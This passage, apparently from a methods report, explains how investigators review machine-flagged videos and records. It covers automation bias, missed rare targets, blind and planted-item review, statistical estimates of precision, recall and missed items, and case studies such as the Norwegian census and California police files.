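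A second reviewer helps a great deal if the two work independently, meaning that one reviewer's mistake does not make the other more likely to make the same one. If both must accept a video, about 90% of the true flags pass (95% × 95%) but only 1% of the false ones (10% × 10%). Precision rises to about 89%, but 88 true flags are lost instead of 45. A team could instead keep every video that either reviewer accepts, which would lose only about two true flags but let nearly 1,900 false ones through.

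| Review of the invented archive | True flags accepted | False flags accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| One reviewer | 855 | 999 | 46% |
| Either of two reviewers | 898 | 1,898 | 32% |
| Both of two independent reviewers | 812 | 100 | 89% |
| Both reviewers, with 500 lookalikes | 812 | 526 | 61% |

In the last row, 500 of the false flags are gas cylinders that look so much like the munition that every reviewer accepts them. Each reviewer also accepts 499 of the other false flags at random. The total is still 999, so each reviewer's error rate is the same as before. But the two reviewers now make most of their mistakes on the same videos, so the second review removes only about half of the errors left after the first.

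Two reviewers who see the same machine output can make the same mistake, just as they can when they share a blind spot. If both see a score of 0.97 and a box drawn around the object, both have the same reason to accept the machine's label. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bias in the Loop* that agreement between people who saw the same machine suggestion can make their labels look better than they are. High agreement between such reviewers is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

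The second reviewer needs to watch only the 1,854 videos that the first reviewer accepted, since the others have already failed. This saves a lot of time, but a reviewer who knows that a colleague accepted everything in the queue is no longer fully independent. The team can reduce this problem by mixing in some rejected videos without identifying them.

A reviewer who looks again sometimes finds what they missed. When people search for a letter T among Ls, they miss 5–10% of the targets. *Error-prone states in visual search* (Wolfe and Choi, 2025) describes earlier research in which these misses were largely random, and if so, a second look should catch most of them. However, *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports that people missed a target both times in 17.8% of one type of display, well above the rate expected by chance. A second look is therefore more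 useful for a reviewer who glanced away than for one who does not recognise a half-buried submunition.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing contrary evidence properly. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that even very experienced radiologists did much worse when the suggestion was wrong.

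*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested the effect of false alarms more directly. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) with and without AI marks, some of which were false.

| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans called unremarkable, no AI | Same scans, false AI mark |
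|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| A lot | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The drops in the mammogram columns overstate the harm, because good suggestions probably raised the starting figures above what the radiologists would have scored alone. The brain-scan study includes an unaided comparison, but each of its percentages comes from only 30 readings. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a larger simulation with 223 health professionals, in which correct AI advice made correct decisions much more likely and wrong advice reduced accuracy below the unaided level.

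People may be swayed by advice in general, not only by advice from machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings (2026)* summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it had. This is a good reason to hide both the detector's score and the first reviewer's decision from the second reviewer.

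A more accurate detector can make the remaining errors harder to catch. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a review that found more automation bias with software that was consistently very accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. About eleven in twelve of the invented detector's flags are wrong, so its reviewers expect to reject most of them. If nine in ten of a new version's flags were right, reviewers would get used to accepting them. People also defer to software more when its output is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, and a written explanation of the output does not reliably help.

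### What a ranked list does to examiners

An automated fingerprint system compares a crime-scene mark with a large set of stored prints and gives an examiner a ranked list of candidates. The examiner then decides whether any match, much as an investigator reviews ranked videos or messages. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, inserted altered lists into the normal casework of 23 qualified examiners, who did not know they were in a study, which makes the results unusually realistic.

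In the main experiment, each examiner received candidate lists for 160 marks of medium or low quality and had to compare each mark with every candidate on its list. The examiners made 55,200 comparisons in total. About half of the lists contained the matching print, which the researchers had placed at or near the top or bottom. Examiners wrongly excluded the match or called it inconclusive in 502 of 1,832 cases (27.4%).

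The match's position made no significant difference to this overall error rate. But examiners spent longest on the top candidate, and when they worked quickly, they were more likely to miss a match lower on the list. They made only 49 false identifications, which were concentrated at the top of the list, and 37 of them may have been clerical slips. Four occurred on 20-candidate lists that contained the true match, and each time the examiner chose a wrong print listed above the right one.

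The low number of false identifications offers limited reassurance because the researchers searched a database of just over 3,000 sets of prints. A search of tens of millions is far more likely to find a nearly identical print from the wrong person. Dror and Wertheim give the example of the Madrid bombing investigation, in which examiners wrongly declared a match after a large database search turned up a remarkably similar print. Investigators who search millions of videos for a particular truck or uniform run the same risk, so they need a stricter standard for declaring a match than they would when comparing two videos from one street.

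### Why people miss rare things

Psychologists call the tendency to miss rare targets the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with artificial baggage images. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed quadrupled, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016).

Trained experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that readers missed 30% of cancers in the clinical setting but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was much more common. The effect can be much larger for extremely rare objects. Players searching for 78 kinds of illegal item in a game found 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according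 to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

People may miss rare targets for two main reasons. They may give up a search sooner when they rarely find anything, and they may demand more evidence before deciding that a target is there. Some misses in the laboratory happen because people press the usual "no" button too soon, so an option to undo the last answer is worth having. Chen and Howe note that this option does not solve the problem in difficult searches.

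The effect may also depend on feedback. In experiments on road hazards and abnormal blood cells, people became more reluctant to report rare targets only if they learned after each decision whether they had been right (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*). Investigators hardly ever get such prompt feedback, so they may be partly protected from the effect.

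A detector helps with this problem by making relevant videos far more common in the review queue. But it also leaves very few among the unflagged videos, where their rarity makes them easiest to miss. A reviewer who checks a few thousand unflagged videos and finds nothing relevant may well have missed one.

### Police reports drafted by AI

Draft One, made by the American company Axon, turns audio from an officer's body camera into a draft police report. The officer edits the draft and signs a statement that they have reviewed it. As one safeguard, the draft always contains gaps for the officer to fill in (ACLU, 2024). But an officer can quickly delete the gaps, according to the digital rights group EFF, which also found no meaningful way to audit how officers use the product. *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes a pilot in Warren, Michigan, in which officers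 had to write as little as 10% of the narrative themselves.

Fradella and White, who study policing and criminal justice, recount an error that Australia's ABC News reported in October 2026. An AI-drafted police report said that someone with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, but in the body-camera footage she said there had been no threats. An officer caught the error while testing the tool on an old case, but the false sentence is the kind an officer might expect to read in such a report. Fradella and White conclude that AI drafting can introduce errors even when officers review the text.

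In the best comparison so far, researchers asked 92 senior officers to rate how accurate 80 finished reports seemed. Officers had drafted 20 of the reports with Draft One. The raters could not tell which 20, but they gave them lower marks for accuracy, enough to move a typical report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th, according to the ACLU. If the original officers reviewed their drafts as the product requires, their review did not remove whatever made the reports seem less accurate.

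These marks are impressions, though, not counts of errors against the recordings. The result could also be due to chance, since the raters scored five qualities, and five independent tests at the 5% level would have a 23% chance of producing at least one apparent difference by luck. A stronger study would plant known errors in drafts and count how many remained after officers signed them.

Legal filings provide clearer evidence that people with a professional duty to check do not always do so. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by April 2026, one tracker had recorded 1,345 incidents in which courts identified fabricated legal citations. The incidents involved 509 attorneys and 16 judges, as well as people representing themselves. A made-up case is about the easiest machine error to catch, since anyone with a legal database can look it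 up. The total can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were correct.

### Hiding the score and the order

The simplest form of blind review hides the detector's score. In Dror and Wertheim's work, however, changing the order affected the examiners, but changing the scores did not. A reviewer who works down a list sorted by score can also roughly guess the scores even when they are hidden.

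A team can also easily hide the order by shuffling the 1,000 highest-scoring videos, so it still starts with the most promising material. It can hide the box that marks the detected object until the reviewer has given an initial answer. Hiding the box would waste a lot of time if the munition appears for only two seconds in a ten-minute video, so it may be better to show the reviewer a one-minute section without the box.

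### Judging before seeing the output

Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, to identify a military target. The cadets then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. They were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public from nine countries, and better at judging when to trust the algorithm.

The experiment cannot show whether committing to an answer first reduces automation bias, because every participant answered before seeing the advice. Comparing it with the medical studies would not settle the question either, because the tasks and participants were very different.

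The method suits transcripts well. In the traffic-stop recording described earlier, a reviewer who listened first might have heard "expired like December" before reading the software's suggestion that a fire had started. The method is harder to apply to a queue of flags, because the reviewer knows that the detector flagged everything in it. The team in the invented archive could remove that clue by mixing the 10,890 flagged videos with an equal number of unflagged ones. But this would double the work and cut the share of relevant videos from 8.3% to about 4%, which could make people miss more of them.

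### Planting known items

Airports in many countries already test baggage screeners by projecting fake weapons into X-ray images. The software tells screeners at once when they have found a fake, and managers can use the results to decide who needs more training.

Planted targets can also help people find real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to search displays for rare letters and mixed in extra displays that always contained one. After each extra display, the software circled the letter. In an eye-tracking experiment with 32 students, the share of real targets they found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant increase in false alarms.

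The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. In another experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os, and those shown planted Ts but no planted Os got no better at finding Os. Planting only intact munitions therefore probably won't help reviewers notice fragments.

Chen and Howe compared planted targets with a system in which two people read every image and a third settled disagreements. Planting increased both correct detections and false alarms, but did not clearly improve people's ability to tell targets from non-targets. The study had only seven pairs of initial readers, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce misses, including having two people search. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced misses, and they also increased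 false alarms. Becker and colleagues note that other researchers did find a benefit from having two people search.

Planting videos that the team knows are false flags is just as useful for testing someone who reviews flags. If a reviewer accepts 20 of 200 planted false flags, their false positive rate is about 10%, with a plausible range of roughly 7% to 15%. The planted videos must resemble the detector's real errors, or the test will be too easy. The team should tell reviewers that it plants videos, keep a separate list of the planted videos and remove them before anyone counts confirmed videos.

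### Rotating reviewers and asking for reasons

The argument for rotating reviewers is that attention fades during a long search. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) tested 60 people on searches in which a target appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays, and attributes most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. This makes rotation sensible, but the experiment did not test it. Moving somebody from one dull queue to another may achieve little, and a new reviewer has to learn the definition of a hit.

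Reviewers can miss more errors when rejecting an output requires extra work and accepting it doesn't. Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check suggested values for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Those who had to supply the correct figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong were more likely to accept wrong suggestions, presumably because accepting was less work. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect.

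Many review forms have this fault, letting reviewers accept a flag with one click but asking them to explain a rejection in a text box. In the invented archive, most flags are false, so about eleven in twelve correct decisions would require the extra work. A better form asks for a short reason either way, such as which visible feature identifies the munition or rules it out. Beck and colleagues did not test that design, but it removes the incentive they found.

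### Language and weapons knowledge

The medical results suggest that expertise reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Very experienced radiologists still rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. They had general experience with the type of image. A munitions specialist may know the precise feature that distinguishes a submunition from a gas cylinder and so could be harder to mislead, but the radiology figures cannot show by how much.

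The comparison of West Point cadets with the public is the closest evidence on whether weapons knowledge helps reviewers catch a machine's errors. The cadets, who learn about military technology and decision-making with AI, showed less automation bias. But they differed from the public in many other ways, so their training may not explain the gap. They also have much less relevant expertise than a specialist who has handled the remains of a particular bomb.

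The case for using reviewers who know the language rests more on common sense than on experiments, since nobody can check a transcript in a language they do not know. Local speakers may also have blind spots, for example about the dialect of a neighbouring region or the habits of an armed group they fear.

Reviewers' attitudes to AI may matter as much as their knowledge. In the emissions experiment, people's views about AI predicted their performance better than their demographics did, and sceptics caught more errors. However, a team should not choose only reviewers who distrust all software, because rejecting too many true flags also damages the investigation.

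### Comparing whole systems

These findings can make machine assistance look worse than it is, because people also make many mistakes without it. The mammogram readers, for example, missed 30% of cancers in clinical work. A fair comparison is between complete systems with and without software, including everything each one misses.

Suppose one person watched all million videos in the invented archive without a detector, found 70% of the relevant ones and wrongly accepted one in every thousand irrelevant ones. That would give 700 true results and 999 false ones. The detector and one reviewer together produce 855 true results and also 999 false ones, and the reviewer watches only about 1% of the archive.

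If automation bias doubles the reviewer's false positive rate to 20%, the assisted system still finds 855 relevant videos but accepts 1,998 irrelevant ones. Its precision is then 30%, compared with 41% for the unaided search. Which system is better depends on whether the team is more worried about missing an attack or reporting a false one. The team could also use some of the time saved to have a second, independent reviewer check the 2,853 accepted videos. Even if that reviewer were just as biased, precision would rise to about 67%, and the two reviewers together would have watched less than 1.4% of the archive.

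Medical trials differ on how much AI assistance helps doctors. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* reports that it improved emergency specialists' results on subtle cases of collapsed lung by 42.6 percentage points. But in a 2024 trial with 50 doctors, those who could use a language model had a median diagnostic score of 76%, against 74% for those who could not. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, so the doctors who could use it mostly failed to benefit from its better answers.

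That trial used written case descriptions, with the relevant facts already collected. An investigator's material may be staged, mislabelled or incomplete, and a model that does well on tidy cases may fail to detect these problems. The result is still a reason not to assume that adding a person always improves a system. A team can test whether it does by giving the same videos, for which it already knows the correct answers, to the detector alone, to reviewers alone and to reviewers who use the detector, then counting the mistakes in each case.

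## How can an investigation measure and correct its remaining errors?

Investigators can estimate how many errors remain after careful review by having specialists check random samples. A few hundred checks are enough to estimate the share of accepted videos that are wrong. Estimating the number of missed videos can take tens of thousands of checks, because the missed videos are scattered among all those the detector did not flag. A team can use these estimates to correct a total, but it must still examine each record before changing it, because the estimates do not show which records are wrong.

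### Checking what reviewers accepted

Two independent reviewers of the invented archive accept 912 videos, of which 812 show the munition. The team does not know that 812 is the correct count, so it draws a random sample of 200 accepted videos and has a munitions specialist who took no part in the review examine them. If the specialist confirms 178, the estimated precision is 89%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 84% to 93%.

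The sample gives a much less precise error rate for any subgroup. If 20 of the 200 videos show night attacks and four of those are wrong, the error rate for night attacks could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 42%. A team that plans to publish a finding about night attacks should draw a separate sample of night-attack videos.

Recall is harder to estimate than precision. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) studied what social media platforms should report under a European law that requires them to disclose the "accuracy" of automated moderation. The keyword filter they tested found only 33% of the toxic comments in a collection of 1.7 million comments. Checking only the comments that the filter removed would not have revealed this.

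### Looking for what the detector missed

In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove that reviewing only the flagged items cannot show how many relevant items were missed. Two archives could have identical flagged videos, while the unflagged videos are all irrelevant in one archive and all relevant in the other. Someone who watched only the flagged videos could not tell the archives apart, however many they watched. Investigators therefore have to sample the unflagged videos.

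Usually the sample contains no relevant videos at all, which does not mean that the detector missed none. If a share p of the unflagged videos is relevant, the chance that n random ones include none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

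Suppose a specialist checks 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged videos in the invented archive and finds no munitions. The upper bound is 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%, and 0.1% of 989,110 is about 989 videos. Even if reviewers had confirmed all 900 true flags, recall could be as low as 900 ÷ (900 + 989), or about 48%.

The true recall is 90%, but the sample is too small to estimate it reliably. With 100 missed videos in the archive, about three in four samples of this size would contain none. Roughly one in five would contain exactly one, and the best estimate would then be 330 missed videos, with an upper bound of about 1,560.

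| Unflagged videos checked, none relevant | Most that could remain (95% bound) | Lowest recall |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 9,891 | 8% |
| 3,000 | 989 | 48% |
| 13,000 | 228 | 80% |
| 30,000 | 99 | 90% |

The team would be unlikely to get the bounds in the table's bottom rows. A sample of 30,000 would contain at least one of the 100 missed videos about 95% of the time, and the bound would then be higher than the table shows.

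A better search method can reduce the number of checks only so far. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove a minimum number of checks for any method that is reliable without assumptions about where the missed items are, even one that chooses each video based on what the earlier ones showed. To show that recall in the invented archive is at least 80%, such a method would need about 4,000 checks on average even if nothing were missing, compared with about 13,000 for simple random sampling.

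Estimating recall precisely takes far more review than establishing a lower bound. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), which covers searches of legal documents, states that a margin of error of five percentage points requires a random sample containing roughly 385 relevant documents. In the invented archive, where one video in a thousand is relevant, reviewers would have to watch about 385,000 videos to find that many relevant ones.

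These figures assume that the specialist never overlooks a munition. If the specialist would notice only 70% of them, which is plausible when targets are this rare (see the previous section), 3,000 checks that find nothing provide only as much evidence as 2,100 perfect checks. The bound then rises to about 1,410 missed videos, and recall could be as low as 39%.

### Flags that reviewers rejected

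Reviewers can also wrongly reject relevant videos. In the previous section, one reviewer rejected 45 of the 900 correctly flagged videos, and sampling the unflagged videos would not reveal those errors.

Lawyers have argued over this problem because courts require parties to search their own files and hand over what is relevant. In ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, Douglas Forrest, who works for a company that provides such searches, gives a hypothetical example with five million documents:

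| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Reviewers marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Nobody reviewed | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

A party that samples only the last group and trusts its reviewers will calculate a recall of 250,000 ÷ 330,000, or 76%. Using all three samples gives 225,000 ÷ 605,000, or 37%. Reviewers in this example wrongly reject many documents, but Forrest also quotes a real comparison by the law firm Redgrave, published in June 2026. Sampling only the documents that the software had discarded gave a recall of 100%, while an expert's blind review of a sample from the whole collection gave 64%. In April 2025, an American judge in a case about insulin prices rejected a plan to sample only the discarded documents and ordered samples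 from the full collection. Forrest's arithmetic is sound, but he is not a neutral observer because he has advised plaintiffs in that litigation.

*Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (2024) adds that recall estimates are valid only if they use independent relevance assessments. The specialist should therefore review accepted, rejected and unflagged videos in one mixed queue, without knowing which group each came from.

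### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Missed videos are usually more common just below the threshold than among the lowest scores. A team can therefore divide the unflagged videos into groups by score, check more videos from the higher-scoring groups, and weight each group's result by the group's size. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) describes this method, called stratified sampling, for document searches.

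Suppose that the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged videos in the invented archive contain 80 of the 100 missed videos, and the other 969,110 contain 20. The specialist checks 1,500 videos chosen at random from each group. On average, six of the first 1,500 will show the munition, which gives an estimate of 6 ÷ 1,500 × 20,000 = 80 missed videos in that group. The second sample will almost certainly contain none. The total estimate of 80 is a little below the true 100, but much closer than the zero or 330 that a simple random sample of 3,000 would usually give.

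The weights are essential because, without them, six hits in 3,000 checks (0.2%) would imply nearly 2,000 missed videos among the 989,110 unflagged ones.

In a simulation by Wei and colleagues, the best version of this method needed up to half as many labels as random sampling. A poor classifier makes the groups less useful but does not bias the estimate, because people still decide which items are relevant. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) sampled equally from ten score groups and reduced the spread of its recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014.

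However, this better estimate does not lower the upper bound on missed videos. The specialist has checked only 1,500 of the 969,110 low-scoring videos, so by the rule of three, up to about 1,940 relevant ones could still have been missed there, more than the 989 from the simple sample. To lower the bound, the team must either check more low-scoring videos or assume that few of them are relevant. That assumption would have failed in the Rio investigation, where the abandoned camera was outside the first model's definition of tampering and could have had a very low score.

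A team can use one method to find missed videos and the other to estimate how many remain. It could watch all 20,000 videos just below the threshold, find the 80 missed ones there and raise the true recall to 98%. If it then found no more missed videos in a random sample of 3,000 from the rest, it could still guarantee a recall of only about 50%.

### Correcting a total

Sometimes investigators want to know how many relevant items there are, such as the number of damaged buildings in a city. The number of flags is a poor answer because it includes false flags and leaves out misses. If the team knows the detector's recall and false positive rate, it can correct for both. The share of items that the detector flags is:

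flagged share = recall × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives in an equivalent form:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

In the fourth section's invented city of 100,000 tiles, a detector flagged 2,780 tiles, or 2.78%. With a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, the corrected share of damaged tiles is (2.78% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), or 2%. This gives 2,000 damaged tiles, which is the correct total.

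In the munition archive, the detector flags 1.089% of videos, and the formula again gives the correct total of 1,000. If the team had measured the false positive rate as 1.1% instead of 1%, the formula would give minus 124 videos. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that the estimate becomes negative whenever the flagged share is lower than the false positive rate. In the city, the same mistake would only change the total from 2,000 to about 1,890. When targets are rare, nearly all flags are false, so a small error in the false positive rate can be larger than the share of videos correctly flagged. Measuring that rate to within 0.1 percentage points would require checking about 38,000 irrelevant videos, and even that would not be precise enough for this archive.

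The correction is also unstable when recall is not much higher than the false positive rate, because the formula then divides by a small number. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the interval can then widen sharply.

The main assumption is that the detector makes errors at the same rates in the archive as in the test. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to correct a model's judgments on 65,704 pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers. In the test, the model had correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. None of the test pairs paired two human comments, so the researchers had to assume that the rates also applied to such pairs. With only three errors among 94, the false positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%.

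The assumption also fails when error rates differ between groups. In the example from the fourth section, the detector found only 40 of the 100 night videos. Dividing 40 by the overall recall of 90% gives 44, less than half the true number. The team needs a separate recall figure for night footage, especially if it wants to compare two armies that attack at different times.

A detector may find nothing because it is weak. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that missed most of the faults in another system and concludes that a near-zero flag rate from such a judge is uninformative about the true fault rate. If a detector has a recall of 20% and an archive holds five relevant videos, it has about a one in three chance of flagging none of them.

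### Combining many model labels with a few human ones

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, avoid using error rates from elsewhere. People label a random sample from the archive itself, and the team uses the model's mistakes on that sample to correct its labels on everything:

corrected share = model's share in the archive − (model's share in the sample − human share in the sample)

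Suppose a collection holds 10,000 detention records, and a model labels 4,000 of them (40%) as mentioning torture. Specialists read 500 random records and find torture mentioned in 180 (36%), while the model labels 205 of the same records (41%) that way. The model's figure is five percentage points too high in the sample, so subtracting five points from 40% gives a corrected share of 35%, or about 3,500 records.

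The specialists' labels alone would have given an estimate of 36%, with a margin of error of about 4.2 points. If the model wrongly labelled 35 of the 500 records as mentioning torture and missed 10 that did, the combined method has a margin of about 2.6 points. This margin is smaller because the model has already labelled every record, so most of the remaining uncertainty is about how often it disagrees with the specialists. To get the same margin without the model, the specialists would have to read more than 1,200 records.

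*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the corrected figure can be unbiased even when the model is badly biased. But a very inaccurate model can make the margin of error wider than it would be with human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adjusting the weight given to the model's labels, down to zero if they are useless.

The basic method assumes that the labelled records are a random sample of the records in question, that the model did not learn from those labels, and that the specialists are right. If the specialists read only the clearest scans, the correction will not apply to faded pages. The method also works poorly for very rare items. A random sample of 500 from the munition archive would probably contain no relevant videos, so the team would first need a much larger sample or one that draws more heavily on videos the model scored highly.

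Neither kind of correction shows which records are wrong. In the detention example, the model's total is about 500 too high because, at the rates in the sample, about 700 records have a false torture label and about 200 lack one they should have. Removing 500 records would therefore not fix the errors. The corrected total can support a statement about the scale of torture in the collection, but not a claim that a particular detainee was tortured, which depends on that person's own record.

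### The Norwegian census

To correct individual records, people have to check them, usually starting with those for which the model's confidence is lowest. Pedersen, Johansen and colleagues (2023), in *More efficient manual review of automatically transcribed tabular data*, did this with the Norwegian census of 1950. A model had transcribed 2.3 million handwritten occupation codes with 97% accuracy. The researchers set aside codes for which the model's confidence was below 65%, along with those that were invalid or missing from the training data. Seven people then reviewed 90,000 images.

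They corrected 62.8% of the codes and agreed with the model on 31.9%. Most of the rest were uncertain. The researchers had chosen the images most likely to have wrong codes, so 62.8% is not the model's overall error rate. It does show that the confidence scores and validity checks were good at directing people to errors.

The errors were worst in rare occupations. The 11 most common occupations made up 70% of the images, and 329 others made up the remaining 30%. For some of the rarest codes in the review, the model was wrong every time. It tended to choose codes that looked similar, for example reading 324 as 224 or 334. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that several occupations would have been missing from the records without manual review. A similar model used on prison registers could leave a small detention centre out of the data by assigning its prisoners to a larger one with a similar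 code.

Two people independently reviewed 9,000 of the images. They agreed on 86.4%, disagreed on 8.9% and were uncertain about the rest. Pedersen and colleagues decided one reviewer per image was enough. That may be reasonable for a census, but an investigator would want a second opinion before recording where someone died. One reviewer also worried that the model's suggestions might have influenced her.

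The reviewers did not check codes that the model had read with high confidence, so any rare code it confidently misread as a common one is still wrong in the data. Pedersen and colleagues suggest checking a random 3% of the high-confidence images, which would help estimate how many such mistakes remain.

### California's police records

HRDAG has used a mix of these checks on California police files. A 2018 state law, the Right to Know Act, gave the public access to records of police shootings, other serious force and certain kinds of misconduct. A coalition of journalists, lawyers and data scientists requests files from nearly 700 agencies and publishes them in a searchable database, the Police Records Access Project. The database went online in August 2025, according to HRDAG's *How LLMs Made the Police Records Access Project Possible* (2025).

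The files arrived with little to show which documents belonged together. Language models extracted names, dates and other facts, which the team used to group the documents into cases. People supervised the work throughout. In HRDAG's *Pulling Back the Curtain on LLMs & Policing Data* (2025), data scientist Tarak Shah reports more than 15,000 distinct incidents.

To test the models, researchers read a sample of original documents and recorded the dates, case types and other details that the software was supposed to extract. The sample covered every year in the collection and every type of agency, according to the Police Records Access Project. This is better than a simple random sample for finding a model that works on city police reports but fails on prison records. The team compared the researchers' answers with the models' and revised the models until they met the team's target.

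Shah says the team put precision ahead of recall because it considered incorrect outputs very harmful. He calls the precision threshold "deliberately high" but gives no figure, so outsiders cannot tell how many wrong dates or case types to expect. People reviewed every case that the software had classified as misconduct, rather than a sample. This protects officers from a false label but does not find misconduct cases that the software put in another category. According to HRDAG's *Naming Police Officers Who Kill in California*, the newer feature that displays officers' names also combines language models with human verification, to separate officers who were directly involved from those whom a file only mentions.

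HRDAG also looked for incidents missing from the files by comparing the cases with state databases on the use of force, deaths in custody and complaints against officers. If a state database listed a shooting for which the team had no documents, the agency had probably sent an incomplete response, and the coalition could ask again. Sampling the coalition's own files could not have revealed these gaps.

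Overlapping lists can also help researchers estimate how many incidents are missing from all of them. Suppose one list has 400 incidents, another has 300, and 200 appear on both. If the lists are independent, the estimated total is 400 × 300 ÷ 200, or 600. The two lists contain 500 different incidents between them, so about 100 are on neither.

This estimate is sensitive to extraction errors. If wrong dates prevent the software from matching 40 of the 200 shared incidents, the estimated total rises from 600 to 750. The estimate also assumes that the lists are independent. Well-known shootings tend to appear on both, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low.

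### Correcting records and retraining the model

When a reviewer corrects a record, the team should keep the old label and add the new one beside it with a date and a reason. For the gas cylinder in the second section's example log entry, an invented history might look like this:

| Version | Date | Label | Source | Reason for change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March | Munition | Detector, version 1 | – |
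| 2 | 10 April | Not the munition | Reviewer A | Valve visible, gas cylinder |
| 3 | 2 June | Unclear | Reviewer B | Second recording shows fins on the object |

If the team kept only the latest label, nobody could tell whether a finding from May relied on the second version.

Another part of the California project shows how corrected labels can improve a model. *Teaching a small classifier to spend expensive attention wisely* (Andrews, 2026) describes a search through about 2.8 million pages for notices telling officers they are under investigation. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap language model, labelled candidate pages, and people checked some of its labels. They found about 88% correct, 7% wrong and 5% ambiguous. The team kept the human decisions in a separate column, and these overrode the model's. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviewed other pages, and the team trained a small classifier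 on the results.

For the final test, the team kept 462 human-checked pages out of training. The classifier had a recall of 92.7% and a precision of 72.7%. These figures imply that it found 101 of 109 notices and wrongly flagged 38 of the other 353 pages.

A combination of two classifiers had learned some of the stronger language model's labeling patterns. It therefore scored higher when the team tested it partly on that model's labels, but the gain disappeared in the separate test on human-checked pages.

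Even so, the final test was not fully independent. The team had already used the same 462 pages, along with others, to choose between types of classifier. The people who checked the pages could also see GPT-4o-mini's answer and explanation. Notices made up nearly a quarter of the test pages but are rare in the full collection, so precision there will differ. Andrews warns that the results are not estimates for the whole collection.

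One suggested use of the scores is to reject, without review, every page that scores below about 0.1. No test page in that range was a notice, but the range covers about 2.6 million pages in the collection, and at most 353 test pages can have scored that low. The rule of three therefore gives an upper bound of 0.85% on the notice rate, or roughly 22,000 missed notices. The real number is probably far smaller, since the team chose test pages that resembled notices. A random sample of the low-scoring pages would give a much better bound.

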